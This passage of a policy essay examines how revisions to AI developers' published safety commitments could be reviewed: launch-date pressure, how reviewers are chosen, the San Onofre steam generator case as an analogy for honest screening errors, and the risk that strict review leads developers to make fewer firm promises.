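Only insiders can enforce that rule, because readers of the published text cannot detect a change in practice, a commitment that a developer has moved into an unpublished protocol, a term that staff have started to read differently, or a reviewer the developer approached and then dropped. Catching these requires embedded evaluators with access to internal records, or employees who feel safe reporting them. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report violations of its requirements, but this helps only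 if the framework's commitments are specific enough to be violated.

### Launch dates and friendly reviewers

A developer can put pressure on its reviewers by submitting a revision days before a launch, when every extra question delays a product. Anthropic applied the new wording in version 2.2 of its policy to a major model eight days after that version took effect, and did the same with version 3.3 after two weeks.

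A revision's date alone is weak evidence of the developer's motive. If a developer releases a significant model every two months, a revision on a random date has a 23% chance of falling within the two weeks before a launch. The motive becomes irrelevant if a loosened commitment applies only to models whose final tests begin after the review ends. The developer then launches under the old text and gains nothing by rushing the revision. It may have to work under two sets of rules for a few weeks, which is inconvenient but not a serious objection to the rule.

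A developer can choose friendly reviewers without anyone being dishonest. Suppose five honest panels each have an independent 30% chance of approving a certain bad revision, because they weigh the evidence differently. There is an 83% chance that at least one would approve it, and a developer that can guess which panel is most lenient can choose that one. Rules against financial interests, such as Anthropic's, don't prevent this, because a reviewer with no conflict can still be predictably lenient.

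The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to approve Anthropic's reviewers partly limits the company's ability to pick a favorable panel. A better safeguard is to draw the panel by lot from a pool the developer doesn't control, let the developer reject one name if it publishes its reason, and list everyone approached. The same rules should apply to the second panel that can overturn a critical objection. Otherwise, a developer that gets an objection from the first panel could pick the reviewers who decide whether to overturn it.

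### Honest mistakes at San Onofre

A developer can give a wrong answer without gaming the test. Between 2009 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the four steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant. A steam generator is a heat exchanger about 20 metres tall, with thousands of thin tubes that keep radioactive water apart from the steam that drives the turbines. The company concluded under Section 50.59 that it didn't need a licence amendment, except for some related changes to its technical specifications. This was the usual practice, as 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under the rule since 1989 and six had done so after getting an amendment.

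On 31 January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked after about 11 months of operation. Inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. The company estimated the public's radiation dose from the leak at a tiny fraction of the legal limit, but it permanently closed both reactors in June 2013.

According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014), NRC inspectors examined the Unit 2 paperwork in 2009 as one of 35 sampled items and raised no concerns. After the plant closed, NRC specialists found that some conclusions had too little support and that the screening had left out changes of method. The Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right to accept the replacement without an amendment.

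*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), the NRC staff's own review, reports that, according to the Inspector General, the replacement changed at least 14 methods of evaluation that were not mentioned in the screening. Edison also switched engineering programs and evaluated the switch as an adjustment to an existing method, when it should have checked whether the NRC had approved the new program for the "intended" use. NRC inspectors classed the violation as minor because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the change would have needed approval.

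The regulator also made a mistake. The Inspector General noted that the inspectors had justified closing the matter by citing approvals for "similar" uses at other plants, which is not what the rule says.

Even with hindsight, NRC officials disagreed about whether Edison had needed an amendment. The leader of the inspection team thought it hadn't, although he acknowledged that sampling could have missed something. A former senior official in the same region thought that Edison should have applied for one and that the NRC would have rejected the design. The acting head of the office that licenses reactors said he couldn't tell.

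Dapas and colleagues concluded that the screening errors had little to do with the leak. The cause was a design error that nobody had recognised. Section 50.59 determines who must approve a change, not whether the design works. The AI test has the same limit. Two careful screeners could clear a new set of evaluations that contains a software bug, because the bug would mislead them too.

Several of these mistakes look just like gaming. Leaving 14 methods off a list has the same effect as burying a deletion, and reading "intended" as "similar" has the same effect as redefining a term. The countermeasures should therefore work whatever the motive, and reviewers should be able to record an error without accusing anyone. The screeners' answer sheet should list everything they examined, including the parts they thought a revision left unchanged. Nuclear plants put about 475 changes per reactor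 through the early screen each year and fully evaluate only about five, so an omission at that stage is unlikely to be noticed.

Publication doesn't help much if nobody has the job of reading what is published. The Inspector General examined 21 recent safety report updates from operators and found that NRC staff had reviewed only five within the 90 days their procedures allowed and had taken more than a year to review nine.

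Some members of the public suspected that Edison had designed the new generators to avoid an amendment. NRC staff considered whether an operator may do that deliberately and found nothing wrong with it, because a change that truly meets none of the criteria keeps the public adequately protected. The same reasoning should apply to the AI test. If a developer reworks the substance of a revision, and not just its wording, until the correct answer to all five questions is no, it has improved the revision.

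### Whether a strict test teaches developers to promise less

The most serious objection to closing all these loopholes is that developers will put fewer promises in writing if withdrawing one means weeks of review and a published opinion. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, already thinks the company's earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

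A simple model shows which promises developers would stop making. Suppose a developer gains 1 unit in reputation and recruitment by making a promise and loses 2 units by withdrawing it. It will make the promise if it thinks the chance of withdrawing it is below 50%. If the test raises the loss from withdrawal to 6 units, the developer will make only promises with a chance below 17%. The public would lose the promises between 17% and 50%, which the developer thought it would probably keep.

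One reply is that readers are better off without those promises. thezvi argues that people relied on Anthropic's earlier commitments, and that going back on them made future coordination harder among developers and between developers and governments. He still thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep them. On this view, a few promises that a company will keep are worth more than many that it may withdraw. But a promise with a 40% chance of withdrawal will more likely than not survive, and in the meantime it can push a company to build safeguards it would otherwise have postponed.

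The compliance frameworks are some evidence for the objection. Once California attached fines to published commitments, Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote separate documents for regulators. Critics consider Anthropic's weaker than its voluntary policy. Both companies kept their fuller voluntary frameworks, so they didn't simply promise less overall. But the test would also apply to the voluntary frameworks, so developers would have nowhere to publish an ambitious promise that they could easily withdraw.

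Anthropic's pauses after it dropped its pledge suggest that a developer can promise less without doing less. But if a developer's practices later weaken, outsiders will have no written commitment to cite.

The test should therefore let a developer list ambitious goals separately from its firm commitments, so that the lighter rules for goals apply to them. Reviewers could also decide within two weeks on changes to any firm commitment less than a year old, so that a developer that regrets trying something new gets a quick answer. That shortcut shouldn't apply to a commitment that replaced an older one, or a developer could replace an old commitment and then quickly withdraw the new one.

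People could check whether the bar is too high by counting a developer's firm commitments a year before and a year after it adopts the test. A sharp fall with no change in the company's practice would suggest that the bar is too high and that reviews should become quicker or cheaper.
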